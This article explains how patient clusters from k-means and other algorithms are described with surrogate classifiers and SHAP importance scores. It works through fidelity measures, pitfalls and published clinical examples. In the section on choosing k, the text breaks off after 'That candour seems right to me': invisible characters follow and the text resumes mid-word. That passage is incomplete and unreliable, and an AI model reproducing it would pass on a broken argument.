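# Explaining patient clusters with surrogate classifiers and feature-importance scores

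## How patients are grouped by algorithm and why the groups need explaining

Cluster analysis is a family of statistical methods that group objects by similarity, without examples of correct groups to learn from. Medical researchers use it to divide several hundred or several thousand patients with the same diagnosis into a handful of groups, based on their laboratory values and vital signs. The algorithm's output doesn't include a reason for the division, so many research teams train a second model to predict each patient's group from the same measurements, then rank the measurements by how heavily that model relies on them. Doctors read the ranking as a description of the groups, and sometimes as a hint about treatment.

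### Why medicine divides up a diagnosis

The appeal of grouping patients is easiest to see in intensive care. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a sudden inflammatory failure of the lungs that can follow pneumonia, sepsis or an injury. Smit, Jonkman and Krijthe (2025), in *Sub-phenotyping in critical care*, count this variety among the likely reasons why randomised trials in ARDS have done so badly. A treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half will look useless on average. They trace the current wave of subgroup studies to work by Calfee and colleagues, who used latent class analysis, a statistical relative of clustering, to separate ARDS patients into a strongly inflamed and a weakly inflamed group. The two groups responded differently to the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotype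 clustering in health care*, write that hardly any oncologist would sort solid tumours only into metastatic and non-metastatic, yet doctors still use divisions about that coarse for other complex diseases.

A clustering algorithm receives a table with one row per patient and one column per variable. *Data-driven subphenotyping of severe ARDS patients requiring VV-ECMO* (Landoll, Strassmann and colleagues, 2026) used a table of 598 rows and 26 columns. The rows were ARDS patients at one German centre who received extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which an external machine adds oxygen to the blood. The columns held median values from about the first 48 hours for variables such as creatinine, C-reactive protein and the machine's pump speed. The table did not include survival. The algorithm's output is essentially one more column, with a whole number for each patient.

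Patients that the algorithm gives the same number form a patient cluster, and the division of all patients into clusters is a partition. Medical papers tend to call a cluster a "phenotype" or "subphenotype" if it looks clinically recognisable, but the name is not evidence that the group exists outside the data table.

### K-means, step by step

K-means is the most used and most taught clustering method, according to *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022). *Cluster Analysis in Diabetes Research*, a systematic review, found that it was also the most common choice in that field.

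K-means works on distances between patients, so the variables first have to share a scale. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, one patient has a serum creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL and a platelet count of 100, and another has 4.0 and 104. The creatinine gap reflects a large difference in kidney function, while the platelet gap is clinically meaningless. But the distance adds up squared differences, so the raw platelet counts contribute more (16) than the creatinine values (9). When each variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the creatinine values become roughly 0.30 and 0.80 and the platelet counts 0.33 and 0.34. The squared differences are then 0.25 for creatinine and 0.0001 for platelets.

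That rescaling is min-max scaling, which maps the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1. The main alternative, standardisation in the narrow sense, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both can influence the clusters. Hennig (2015) points out in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that one extreme value squeezes the other values together on a min-max scale, so the variable then has little effect on the clusters. Landoll and colleagues capped extreme values before applying min-max scaling, aiming for all 26 variables to contribute equally to the distances. But this equalises only the ranges, so a variable on which most patients have similar values still contributes less than one on which they vary widely.

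The choice of columns probably matters even more, since it determines which patients count as similar. Landoll and colleagues also clustered their patients separately on inflammation variables, kidney and liver variables, coagulation, ECMO settings, and ventilator settings, and got a different set of three groups each time.

With the table ready, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k.
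2. The algorithm picks k starting centres, for instance k patients at random.
3. It assigns every patient to the nearest centre.
4. It moves each centre to the mean of the patients now assigned to it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the assignments stop changing.

The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the sum of squared errors (SSE), the squared distance from each patient to the nearest centre, added up over all N patients:

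$$\text{SSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j=1,\dots,k} \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the row of patient i and $c_j$ is centre j.

In a small example, six patients have values of 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 on a single variable, and the algorithm divides them into two clusters. The starting centres happen to be the patients at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the patient at 1 is assigned to the first centre. The other five are assigned to the second, which moves to their mean, 6.4, and the SSE is 53.2. In the second round, the patients at 2 and 3 switch to the first cluster because they are closer to 1 than to 6.4. The centres move to 2 and 9, and the SSE drops to 4. A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

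Neither step can raise the SSE, and there are only finitely many partitions, so the procedure always ends, though not always at the best partition. The usual remedy, according to *Clustering*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, is to repeat the run from different starting centres and keep the best result. *Unsupervised cardiometabolic phenotyping unmasks residual MACCE risk beyond LDL-C*, a study of heart attack patients, used 100 random starts.

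K-means also has preferences of its own. Hennig notes that it tends towards round clusters of roughly equal size, and pays little attention to whether there is a gap between them. Other families of algorithm have other preferences:

- Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every patient alone and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, which leaves a tree for the researcher to cut at some height.
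- Density-based methods such as DBSCAN look for crowded regions with sparse regions between them, and leave stragglers without a cluster.
- Neural-network methods such as deep embedded clustering train a network to compress each patient's record into a few numbers, and form the clusters among the compressed records.

### Choosing k and comparing partitions

K-means returns exactly k clusters whatever the data look like, so somebody has to choose k. Minimising the SSE is no help in choosing it, because the SSE keeps falling as k grows. For the six patients above, it is 77.5 with one cluster, 4 with two and 2.5 with three. The third cluster only splits one of the two obvious groups, and there are four equally good ways to do that, so which patient ends up alone would depend on the starting centres.

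Researchers often choose the number of clusters, k, with the elbow method, in which they plot the sum of squared errors against k and take the point where the curve bends. Schubert argues that they should abandon it because the curve bends in much the same way for data with no groups, and stretching an axis can move the apparent elbow. On an artificial dataset with 25 clusters, published formulas for locating the elbow gave answers between 3 and 38.

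A better-founded measure is the silhouette. For one patient, let a be the mean distance to the other members of the same cluster, and b the mean distance to the members of the next nearest cluster. The silhouette is then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The silhouette runs from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean that the patient sits well inside the cluster, values near 0 mean that the patient is on the border between two clusters, and negative values suggest that the patient is in the wrong cluster. The patient at 3 in the example has a = 1.5 (the mean of 2 and 1) and b = 6 (the mean of 5, 6 and 7), so s = 4.5/6 = 0.75. The average over all six patients is 0.81. If the patient at 8 becomes a separate cluster, the average falls to 0.47, so here the silhouette correctly favours two clusters over three. However, it can never be used to select k = 1, because it needs a neighbouring cluster for the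 comparison.

Clinical researchers usually choose k using both indices and judgement. In the heart attack study, the researchers compared k = 2 to 6 on four indices and also weighed clinical interpretability. *Interpretable Clustering for Patient Phenotyping using Advanced Machine Learning Models*, a 2024 conference paper by Zawadzki and Parvaneh, starts from six clusters among 581 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. The elbow, the silhouette and a criterion that penalises extra clusters all indicated six, although two of the clusters contain only 25 and 13 patients. Landoll and colleagues inspected several indices for two to five clusters but used three everywhere, describing this as a "deliberate study-design choice" in line with earlier ARDS research.

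That candour seems right to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

thodologists of Hennig's persuasion, who hold that a dataset has no single true number of clusters, that each index merely defines "best" in its own way, and that fixing k by hand is often just as legitimate. It does mean that the number three is an input to the ECMO study and not one of its findings.

Researchers also need to compare two partitions of the same patients, for instance from two random starts. Matching the labels directly fails, because cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. The Rand index gets round this by looking at pairs of patients, and counts the share of pairs on which the partitions agree (together in both, or apart in both). Scikit-learn's manual has an example with six items. One partition groups them as {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, the other as {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Of the 15 pairs, 2 are together in both and 8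 are apart in both, which makes 10/15, or 0.67. That sounds respectable, but random partitions with the same group sizes would agree on 0.56 of the pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes this chance agreement:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0.67 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.24$$

An ARI of 1 means identical partitions, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Landoll and colleagues report mean ARIs of at least 0.98 across 50 random seeds, and at least 0.93 when they repeatedly clustered random samples of 80% of their patients.

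### From numbers to names

Even if a partition does well on all of these measures, the doctor learns only that the patient belongs to cluster 2, and the number is arbitrary.

The natural next step is a table of averages, which is sometimes enough. In the heart valve data, cluster 5 has a mean creatinine of 5.5 mg/dL against 1.2 to 1.5 in the others, so its patients have failing kidneys. Clusters 1 and 2 are harder to interpret. They have the same mean age (84.3) and creatinine (1.3) but differ in the size of the valve opening, the amount of calcium on the valve and several other variables at once. The full table has 102 means, and significance tests don't shorten it. All 17 variables pass, including an eccentricity index that rounds to 0.2 in every cluster. Schubert explains that such tests are invalid here because the algorithm has already optimised the cluster means. Averages, taken one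 variable at a time, also don't show which combination of variables puts a patient in one cluster rather than another.

This is the gap that the second model is supposed to fill. The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Cluster the patients.
2. Treat the cluster numbers as labels, much as if a doctor had made the diagnosis.
3. Fit a surrogate classifier, a supervised model that predicts the label from the variables.
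4. Give each variable an importance score, usually from SHAP values, which divide the model's output for one patient into a share per variable.
5. Name the groups after the variables that score highest or differ most.

Landoll and colleagues followed this route in intensive care, explaining that k-means clusters are often difficult to interpret, and Zawadzki and Parvaneh followed it for heart valve replacement. In a far larger study, *A population-based study exploring phenotypic clusters and clinical outcomes in stroke*, Akyea, Ntaios and colleagues (2023) clustered 48,114 British patients on 39 variables selected from 336 candidates. They found four clusters and trained one model for each to distinguish its members from all other patients. Age, blood pressure, a diagnosis of hypertension, LDL cholesterol and the strength of the prescribed statin were most often the important predictors.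 The clearest example of the naming step is in *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury*, where the three clusters were named Stable, Shock and Neurologically Compromised. *Prehospital Risk Stratification Using Unsupervised Machine Learning in STEMI*, on heart attacks, uses a similar pipeline, as does *Predicting patient-related outcomes after atrial fibrillation ablation*, where anxiety was among the variables that best distinguished the groups.

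### Three questions that a name runs together

A name like "Shock" suggests that the group is distinct, that it also exists at other hospitals, and that doctors should treat it differently. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

An importance ranking gives indirect evidence of what separates the groups in a dataset, because it describes the surrogate classifier and not the clustering itself. The differences between groups may have little to do with disease. When Landoll and colleagues clustered patients on the ECMO variables, one group stood clearly apart because of its pump speeds, and they attributed this to differences between the makes of machine.

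The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's 2023 definition of a subphenotype, quoted in *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, requires the group to be "reproducible in different populations". High ARI values across random seeds and subsamples are weaker evidence than finding the same groups in a different population, since every subsample in the ECMO study came from the same referral centre. Loftus and colleagues call for validation on an independent, external dataset, and warn that every clustering method returns groups even when the data contain none.

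How much reproducibility matters depends on what the clusters are for. Hennig distinguishes "realist" aims, where researchers hope to discover a structure that already exists, from "constructive" aims, where they only want a practical division. Loftus and colleagues make a similar distinction between data that are like apples and oranges, which belong in separate baskets, and data that are like a pizza, which people can slice however they like. A hospital that wants three workable care pathways can accept an arbitrary division. Reproducibility matters more when researchers announce newly identified phenotypes, because they are claiming to have found groups that already existed.

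Whether the groups matter for care can depend on which outcome researchers pick. In the stroke study, cluster 1 had the lowest rate of recurrent stroke or cardiovascular death, 15.1 per 100 person-years against 23.2 in cluster 4, but the highest rate of coronary heart disease, 1.84 against 1.03. Patients were typically 68 years old in cluster 1 and 83 in cluster 4, so age may explain much of the first difference. Even if the groups' risks really differ, doctors can use the groups to choose a treatment only if they respond differently to it, as the two ARDS groups did to ventilator pressure.

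## Training a classifier on the cluster labels

Before fitting a surrogate classifier to the cluster labels, researchers have to choose which variables to include, whether to fit one model or several, and how flexible to make the model. Each choice affects what the importance ranking describes.

### Inputs, labels and held-out patients

Studies usually train the classifier on the same variables they used for clustering. *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury*, for example, reused the standardised admission measurements from its k-means clustering.

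The choice of variables for training the classifier is less obvious when the clustering ran on a compressed version of the record. *Identifying clinically important COPD sub-types using data-driven approaches* compressed 15 variables from patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) using multiple correspondence analysis, which summarises categorical variables in a few dimensions, and ran k-means on the result. It then trained a decision tree on the 15 original variables, because the compressed dimensions are of little use to a doctor. The tree predicted the k-means cluster correctly for 96% of the patients kept out of training.

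In *Identification, explanation and clinical evaluation of hospital patient subtypes*, Werner, Clark and colleagues (2023) reduced six vital signs from 95,825 hospital admissions in Bristol to a low-dimensional map and identified five clusters as dense regions of the map. They then explained the clusters with decision trees that used the scaled vital signs. For four of the clusters, oxygen saturation received nearly all the importance. The table of averages explains this, since three of those clusters consist almost entirely of patients with a saturation of exactly 98%, 99% or 100%. The surrogate was useful here because it described positions on an abstract map in terms a clinician can judge, even if the clinician concludes that a difference of one percentage point is too small to define a subtype.

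A single multi-class model can learn all the cluster labels at once, or each cluster can have its own model, trained with the label 1 for its members and 0 for all other patients. *Beyond Feature Importance* (Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues, 2026) describes this second approach, called one-versus-rest. Zawadzki and Parvaneh prefer it for interpreting their heart valve clusters, partly because a single multi-class tree makes it harder to see which variables matter for which cluster. However, the patients labelled 0 come mostly from the largest clusters, so a variable that separates a small cluster from its nearest neighbour may score low because it hardly helps separate that cluster from the rest. Separate models can also conflict, so that together they assign a patient to two clusters or to none.

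Researchers normally test the classifier on patients it was not trained on. They either set aside about 20% of the patients or use cross-validation, which splits the patients into five or ten groups and tests on each group in turn. *Heterogeneous pathways to depressive and anxiety disorders* used five-fold cross-validation both to test a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and to tune its settings. Using the same test results to choose the settings and report the score makes the score slightly too high.

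Small test sets are a more visible problem. *Clinical heterogeneity in chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy* reports 81% accuracy for a pruned tree on 64 held-out patients. With so few patients, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

Held-out patients are new to the classifier but usually not to the clustering, because the algorithm grouped all the patients before the split, so they helped shape the labels they are tested on. A good held-out score therefore shows that the classifier has learned this partition, but not whether a fresh sample would produce the same one. The COPD researchers checked this by rerunning the whole clustering on separate test data and comparing the result with the tree's assignments. The agreement was 92% on the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them.

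### How to measure fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is accuracy, the share of patients the surrogate assigns to the right cluster. Accuracy misleads when the clusters differ in size. Parsons, Barlow and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling scalable clinical interpretation of machine learning (ML)-based phenotypes*, divided 1,062 heart failure patients at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London into clusters of 120, 874 and 68. A useless surrogate that puts every patient in the largest cluster would be 82% accurate.

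Other measures expose it. Recall is the share of a cluster's members that the surrogate finds, and precision is the share of its predictions for that cluster that are correct. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Measure | Definition | Score of the useless surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients with the correct label | 0.82 |
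| Balanced accuracy | Mean recall over the clusters | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | Mean F1 over the clusters | 0.30 |
| ARI | Chance-corrected agreement on pairs of patients | 0 |

The balanced accuracy expected from guessing depends on the number of clusters. It is 0.33 with three clusters and 0.5 in a one-versus-rest model, so a score of 0.5 is modestly better than guessing in the first case and no better in the second.

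One-versus-rest models make the imbalance worse. The smallest Bristol cluster has 453 of the 95,825 admissions, so a model that never predicts it is 99.5% accurate. Werner and colleagues do not report any measure of fidelity, so it is hard to know how far to trust their importance values.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) discusses local surrogates, which imitate a model near one case. It recommends checking whether the surrogate beats a named reference predictor and measuring fidelity in the regions that matter as well as on average, because the same surrogate can score differently depending on which cases are tested.

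For patient clusters, the obvious regions to check separately are the clusters themselves. Suleimenov, Assemov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel*, grouped 21,832 blood test records from Kazakhstan into four clusters. They then tested how well simple rules based on the laboratory's "high" and "low" flags reproduced the categories in the final reports, which were the cluster labels after some corrections by rule. Overall agreement was 77%, but the rules recovered 100% of one category, 92% of another, 46% of a small group with very high glucose, and only 30% of the group with high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. Balanced accuracy, the mean of these four rates, is 67%. The overall figure doesn't show that the rules miss most of the last group, the one pattern the flags can't detect because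 each value usually stays within its reference limits.

### Copying a rule that already exists

For k-means, the surrogate approximates a function that researchers already know exactly. They can assign a new patient to a cluster by rescaling the measurements with the original constants and finding the nearest centre. Suleimenov and colleagues did this without a classifier to test how well their clusters generalise. They fitted the scaling and the centres on 10,450 records from two cities, then applied both unchanged to 11,382 other records.

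The rule also has a simple shape. The squared distance from patient x to centre $c_j$ is

$$\lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,c_j \cdot x + \lVert c_j \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every cluster, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of $2\,c_j \cdot x - \lVert c_j \rVert^2$, which is a weighted sum of the patient's variables plus a constant. Logistic regression also gives each cluster a weighted sum plus a constant, so in principle it can reproduce the k-means assignments exactly, provided it receives the variables on the same scale as k-means did.

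A decision tree can't split patients directly on a sum of variables, because it uses yes/no questions about one variable at a time ("is creatinine above 4?"). Suppose two blood values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and k-means splits the patients by whether the sum of the two standardised values is above zero. A tree with one question about one value puts one patient in six in the wrong cluster. With 25 variables that contribute equally and have correlations of 0.2, a single question misplaces about 34% of patients. More questions reduce the error, but each extra level can double the number of rules a doctor has to read.

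Boosted trees add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, and approximate a slanted boundary much more closely. Hundreds of trees are too many to read, though, so researchers who choose them depend on importance scores to explain the clusters.

The published comparisons only partly fit this picture. In *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery*, Yu and Chiu (2026) used k-means to divide 2,146 British adults into four dietary patterns, based on 25 nutrient and food variables adjusted for total energy intake. On the held-out fifth of participants, logistic regression reached a macro-F1 of 0.963, boosted trees 0.920 and a random forest 0.887. They took the linear model's higher score as a sign that relatively linear combinations of foods and nutrients separate the patterns. By the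 algebra above, that is true of every k-means partition on standardised variables, so the result reflects the use of k-means and gives very little information about British diets.

In the heart valve data, which Zawadzki and Parvaneh also clustered with k-means, the order was different. Boosted trees reached an F1 of 0.879, logistic regression 0.816 and a single decision tree 0.662. The tree's poor result is expected from the geometry. The result for logistic regression is more puzzling, and the paper does not explain it. The classifier may have received the variables in their original units, where calcium volumes run into the hundreds while an eccentricity index stays near 0.2. Three other tree-based models scored between 0.871 and 0.875, so the choice of boosted trees was nearly arbitrary. Zawadzki and Parvaneh refitted the boosted trees on all 581 patients before computing SHAP values,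 so the F1 score comes from models very similar to the one they explained, not from that model itself.

### Supplying a rule that the algorithm never used

Standard hierarchical and density-based clustering methods have no procedure for assigning a new patient to a cluster. In *GALACTIC*, a method for explaining clusters of time series, Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and colleagues (2026) note that many modern clustering algorithms would need retraining to place a new case. They therefore fit a surrogate to the observed labels, require near-perfect accuracy on those data, and make no claim about cases unlike them.

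Some neural networks compress each patient's record and compare it with cluster centres. They can usually assign a new patient to a cluster, but people cannot read the rule they use. If researchers merge the results of many such runs into one partition, they no longer have even that rule.

In these situations, the surrogate provides its own rule for assigning patients to clusters, which medical researchers often want for practical reasons. *Clinical and biological clusters of sepsis patients using hierarchical clustering* uses a tree with six variables available on admission, so that doctors can assign new patients. In *A cluster analysis of neonates using clinical signs*, a study of newborns in Kenya, the researchers ranked clinical signs by SHAP value, picked the prominent ones by eye, and fitted a small logistic regression to 33,094 admissions from 8 hospitals. They then tested it on 23,704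 admissions from 13 others. Their original method, latent class analysis, could already assign new patients by itself, so the main benefit of the small model is that it needs fewer measurements.

Between the observed patients, there is no exact answer to check such a rule against, as there is with k-means. Two surrogates can match the labels equally well and still draw different boundaries through the gaps. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for engineering and social simulations, where models with identical accuracy can rely on completely different internal logic. The most direct test is to run the clustering again on new patients and compare the results, as the COPD researchers did.

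It also matters whether later analyses use the original clusters or the groups the classifier predicts. In *Clinical phenotypes of ANCA-associated vasculitis using ensemble clustering*, Inoue, Kida and colleagues (2026) studied 481 Japanese patients with this disease, which inflames small blood vessels. They combined thousands of clusterings into four clusters, trained boosted trees on the labels, and built a single decision tree from the 20 variables with the highest SHAP values. The tree's groups matched the original clusters well but were far from identical to them (ARI 0.72). The researchers then compared survival, relapse and response to treatment across the tree's groups. This choice is legitimate and practical, because another hospital could use the tree. But the survival curves describe the tree's groups, and some patients in those groups came from a different original cluster.

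### Why high accuracy is no surprise

The clustering algorithm computes each patient's label from the same variables that the classifier receives, so the inputs contain everything needed to reconstruct it. The classifier can be inaccurate only because it is too simple or was trained on too few patients. In ordinary medical prediction, by contrast, the target is measured separately. A model that predicts death from blood tests can be inaccurate however good the data are, because death also depends on things that the tests don't capture.

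Yu and Chiu write that their design "can appear circular" if readers take it for ordinary outcome prediction, a point few papers of this kind make so openly. They treat the score of 0.963 as evidence that the classifier can reproduce and explain the clusters, not as evidence about health or other populations.

Even so, they slightly overstate the cross-validation result when they take it as a sign that the cluster structure is "highly reproducible". Cross-validation kept the partition fixed and changed only which patients the classifier was trained on. When they resampled the participants and clustered again, the new partitions agreed with the original at an ARI of 0.676. When they clustered on the ten food groups alone, without the nutrients, the agreement fell to 0.244. The silhouette was 0.07, so the four patterns overlap heavily. A macro-F1 of 0.963 is compatible with this instability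 and overlap, and a surrogate can score about as well on data that contain no groups.

Despite this circularity, a classifier that copies the partition faithfully is useful for finding out which variables the partition depends on. The held-out score is a reasonable check on how faithful the copy is, but presenting it as support for the clusters is a mistake. A test that could support them would need information the clustering didn't use, such as survival or a variable left out of the table.

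### A cluster that the tree could not reproduce

Parsons and colleagues report both a near-perfect surrogate and a failed one. They used records from hospital groups in Oxford and at Chelsea and Westminster for patients with a first acute episode of heart failure (1,430 and 1,062 patients) or a first ischaemic stroke admission (1,480 and 916). They wanted subgroups that differ in outcomes such as mortality and can be defined by a few inclusion and exclusion criteria, for instance to recruit patients for a trial.

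They encoded the diagnoses, procedures, medicines and laboratory values in three ways and clustered each version with two kinds of neural network. This produced more results than clinicians could read, including ten partitions with 72 clusters in total for the Oxford heart failure patients alone. To reduce the number of clusters, they used meta clustering, which groups patients by how often the separate runs had put them together, and ended up with partitions of three and five clusters. They then trained decision trees on the original input variables to predict the cluster labels. They used five-fold cross-validation without a separate test set, reasoning that the trees were only for explanation. That reasoning holds for describing the patients at hand but is weaker for criteria meant to select new patients for a trial.

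The three heart failure clusters at Chelsea and Westminster also came from meta clustering. A very shallow tree reproduced them with a balanced accuracy of 0.995, far above the 0.33 that the useless surrogate in the table above would score. Mortality differed significantly between the original clusters and between the tree's groups. The tree relied largely on procedure codes, which may reflect what the hospital decided to do as much as how ill the patient was.

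The Oxford stroke patients were harder to classify. The researchers were looking for a cluster with raised mortality and found one, cluster 7 of seven, but the tree failed to capture it, with a balanced accuracy of 0.509. When they simplified the task to separating cluster 7 from all other patients, the figure rose to 0.659. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 0.509 is an average over all seven clusters, where guessing gives 0.14. If it is, the two figures are not comparable and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In the group that the simplified tree picked out, the mortality difference was no longer significant.

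An example with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose 300 of 1,500 patients belong to the high-risk cluster, and 50% of them die, compared with 30% of the other patients. A tree identifies 52% of the cluster's members and correctly excludes 80% of the other patients, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. The group it selects contains 156 true members and 240 outsiders. If all patients keep the risk of their original cluster, mortality is 38% in the tree's group and 33% among the rest. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 5, which would be hard to detect in most studies of this size.

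When fidelity is this low, the tree describes cluster 7 very poorly. Its variables describe the patients the tree assigns to the cluster, and that group doesn't have the raised mortality. Naming cluster 7 after those variables would attach the description of one set of patients to the survival curve of another.

The failure still narrows down what may be wrong. Parsons and colleagues attributed some of the low accuracies to their trees' inability to use the order of events, which they had already averaged away. Another possible explanation is that cluster 7 depends on many variables at once. Fitting boosted trees to the same inputs would help distinguish these explanations. If boosted trees reproduced the cluster well, it would have a definition, but one too complicated for a short list of criteria. If they also failed, the labels would depend on something missing from the inputs or on accidents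 of the network's training.

Parsons and colleagues fell back on comparing cluster 7 with the other patients. Its members more often had atrial fibrillation and problems with walking, and less often received treatment to dissolve or remove the clot. This comparison describes the actual cluster, however well the surrogate performs. They also routinely compute outcome statistics for both the original clusters and the surrogate's groups. In another stroke cluster, the surrogate's version gave much weaker evidence for a difference in bleeding but stronger evidence for a difference in mortality, so a surrogate's groups can show stronger evidence of a difference than the clusters they are supposed to explain.

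### Which patients the surrogate gets wrong

When fidelity is high but imperfect, the errors tend to lie near the boundaries between clusters, because a slightly misplaced boundary misclassifies only the patients between it and the true one. In *Geometric morphometrics based diagnostic model for Skeletal Class III patients*, Faria-Teixeira, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) grouped 655 patients into six k-means clusters by jaw shape. When they repeated the clustering on 80% of the patients, only 69% of the assignments matched the original. A classifier for new patients was right in 64% of cases. The patients who changed cluster in the repeated runs lay further from their cluster's centre, and the researchers interpret them as borderline cases.

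That is plausible, but distance from the centre is an imperfect sign of it, because a patient can be far from the centre on a side with no neighbouring cluster. Suleimenov and colleagues measured both this distance and a margin, $(d_2 - d_1)/d_1$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the patient's distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres. Only 34% of the patients with a margin below 0.10, who are almost on the boundary between two clusters, were also unusually far from their own centre.

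The number of patients affected depends on how well the clusters separate. In the blood test data, 22% of patients had a margin below 0.25. The share is probably much larger in the dietary study, where the silhouette was 0.07. A surrogate that misclassifies only patients with small margins can still describe the typical member of each cluster well. It is less suited to explaining why a patient near the boundary belongs to one group, since a slightly different model or blood sample would have put them in the other. Reporting fidelity separately for patients with small and large margins would take a few lines of code, at least for k-means, where the margin is easy to compute.

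## How importance scores are computed and read

Most clinical studies that explain clusters with a surrogate classifier compute SHAP values, which are specific to each patient. For a given patient, the classifier outputs one number per cluster, such as the probability of belonging to cluster 1. This number usually differs from the average over all patients, and the SHAP values divide the difference among the variables.

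### Sharing out one prediction

The rule for dividing credit among the variables comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. Applied to a classifier, it starts from the average output, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the patient. The patient's variables are then revealed one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes in the expected output. Since these changes depend on the order in which the variables are revealed, the rule averages them over all possible orders.

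Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe a model that outputs a risk of 80 for people who have both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, and revealing the cough then raises it from 40 to 80. Each symptom therefore gets 20 points when revealed first and 40 when revealed second. These average to 30 per symptom, and the two averages add up to the 60-point difference between the patient's output and the average output. When the researchers asked 34 people online to split the 60 points as they saw fit, an equal split was the most common answer.

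In symbols, with M variables in the set N, the credit of variable j is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here S is a set of variables already revealed, and v(S) is the expected output when only those are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before j. With two variables, the fraction is always 1/2.

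For independent variables, v(S) is easy to estimate by keeping the patient's own values for the variables in S, filling in the others from other patients' records, and averaging the outputs. For correlated variables, this creates combinations that rarely occur, and other ways of filling in the values give different credits. In Cickovic and Serafino's simulations in *Explainability in machine learning*, rankings that were nearly perfect for independent variables got much worse at an average correlation of only about 0.2.

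The sum is also long, since even 26 variables, as in the ECMO study, have about 67 million subsets. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a shortcut that gives exact values for tree models. It explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree model with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. This speed is probably one reason so many medical researchers choose boosted trees as the surrogate.

The case for Shapley's rule over other ways of sharing credit is a uniqueness proof. Among methods that give each variable one number and add the numbers up, it is the only one with three properties:

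- The credits add up to the output minus the average.
- A variable that is missing gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that a variable has a larger effect, its credit never goes down.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) adds symmetry to the list of useful properties, meaning that two variables that always contribute equally get equal credit.

### One number per patient, variable and cluster

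A surrogate that scores several clusters has a separate set of SHAP values for each. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, describe the result as a three-dimensional array of patients by variables by classes. For 598 patients, 26 variables and 3 clusters, the array contains 46,644 values.

The sign of a SHAP value shows whether the variable raises or lowers the model's output for that cluster, compared with the average patient. A positive value for lactate in cluster 2 means that the patient's lactate raises the output for cluster 2. It doesn't mean that the patient is sicker, since cluster 2 could be the healthiest group. If the outputs are probabilities, which add up to 1, a variable's SHAP values for one patient add up to 0 across the clusters, so a variable that makes one cluster more likely makes the others less likely overall.

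The size of a SHAP value depends on the scale of the model's output. Many boosted-tree models are explained on the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit. The probability scale does have a limit. If a third of the patients belong to a cluster, the SHAP values of a member whom the model recognises with certainty add up to 0.67, however extreme the measurements are. A SHAP value of 0.4 is therefore large on the probability scale but modest on the log-odds scale, and readers can't judge it if the paper doesn't name the scale.

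### An exact example with k-means

For k-means with two clusters, the SHAP values can be worked out by hand, because the assignment rule is a weighted sum. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two centres, and let the score s(x) be the squared distance from the patient to centre 2 minus the squared distance to centre 1. The patient belongs to cluster 1 when the score is positive. Multiplying out gives

$$s(x) = 2(m_1 - m_2)\cdot x + \lVert m_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert m_1 \rVert^2$$

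Each variable adds its own term to this score, regardless of the others. Revealing a variable therefore changes the expected score by the same amount in every order, and the long Shapley sum shrinks to

$$\phi_j = 2(m_{1j} - m_{2j})(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean of variable j over all patients. In the following example, the variables are standardised, so all the means are 0.

| Variable | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Weight 2(m₁ − m₂) | Patient's value | Credit |
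|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Heart rate | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Creatinine | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

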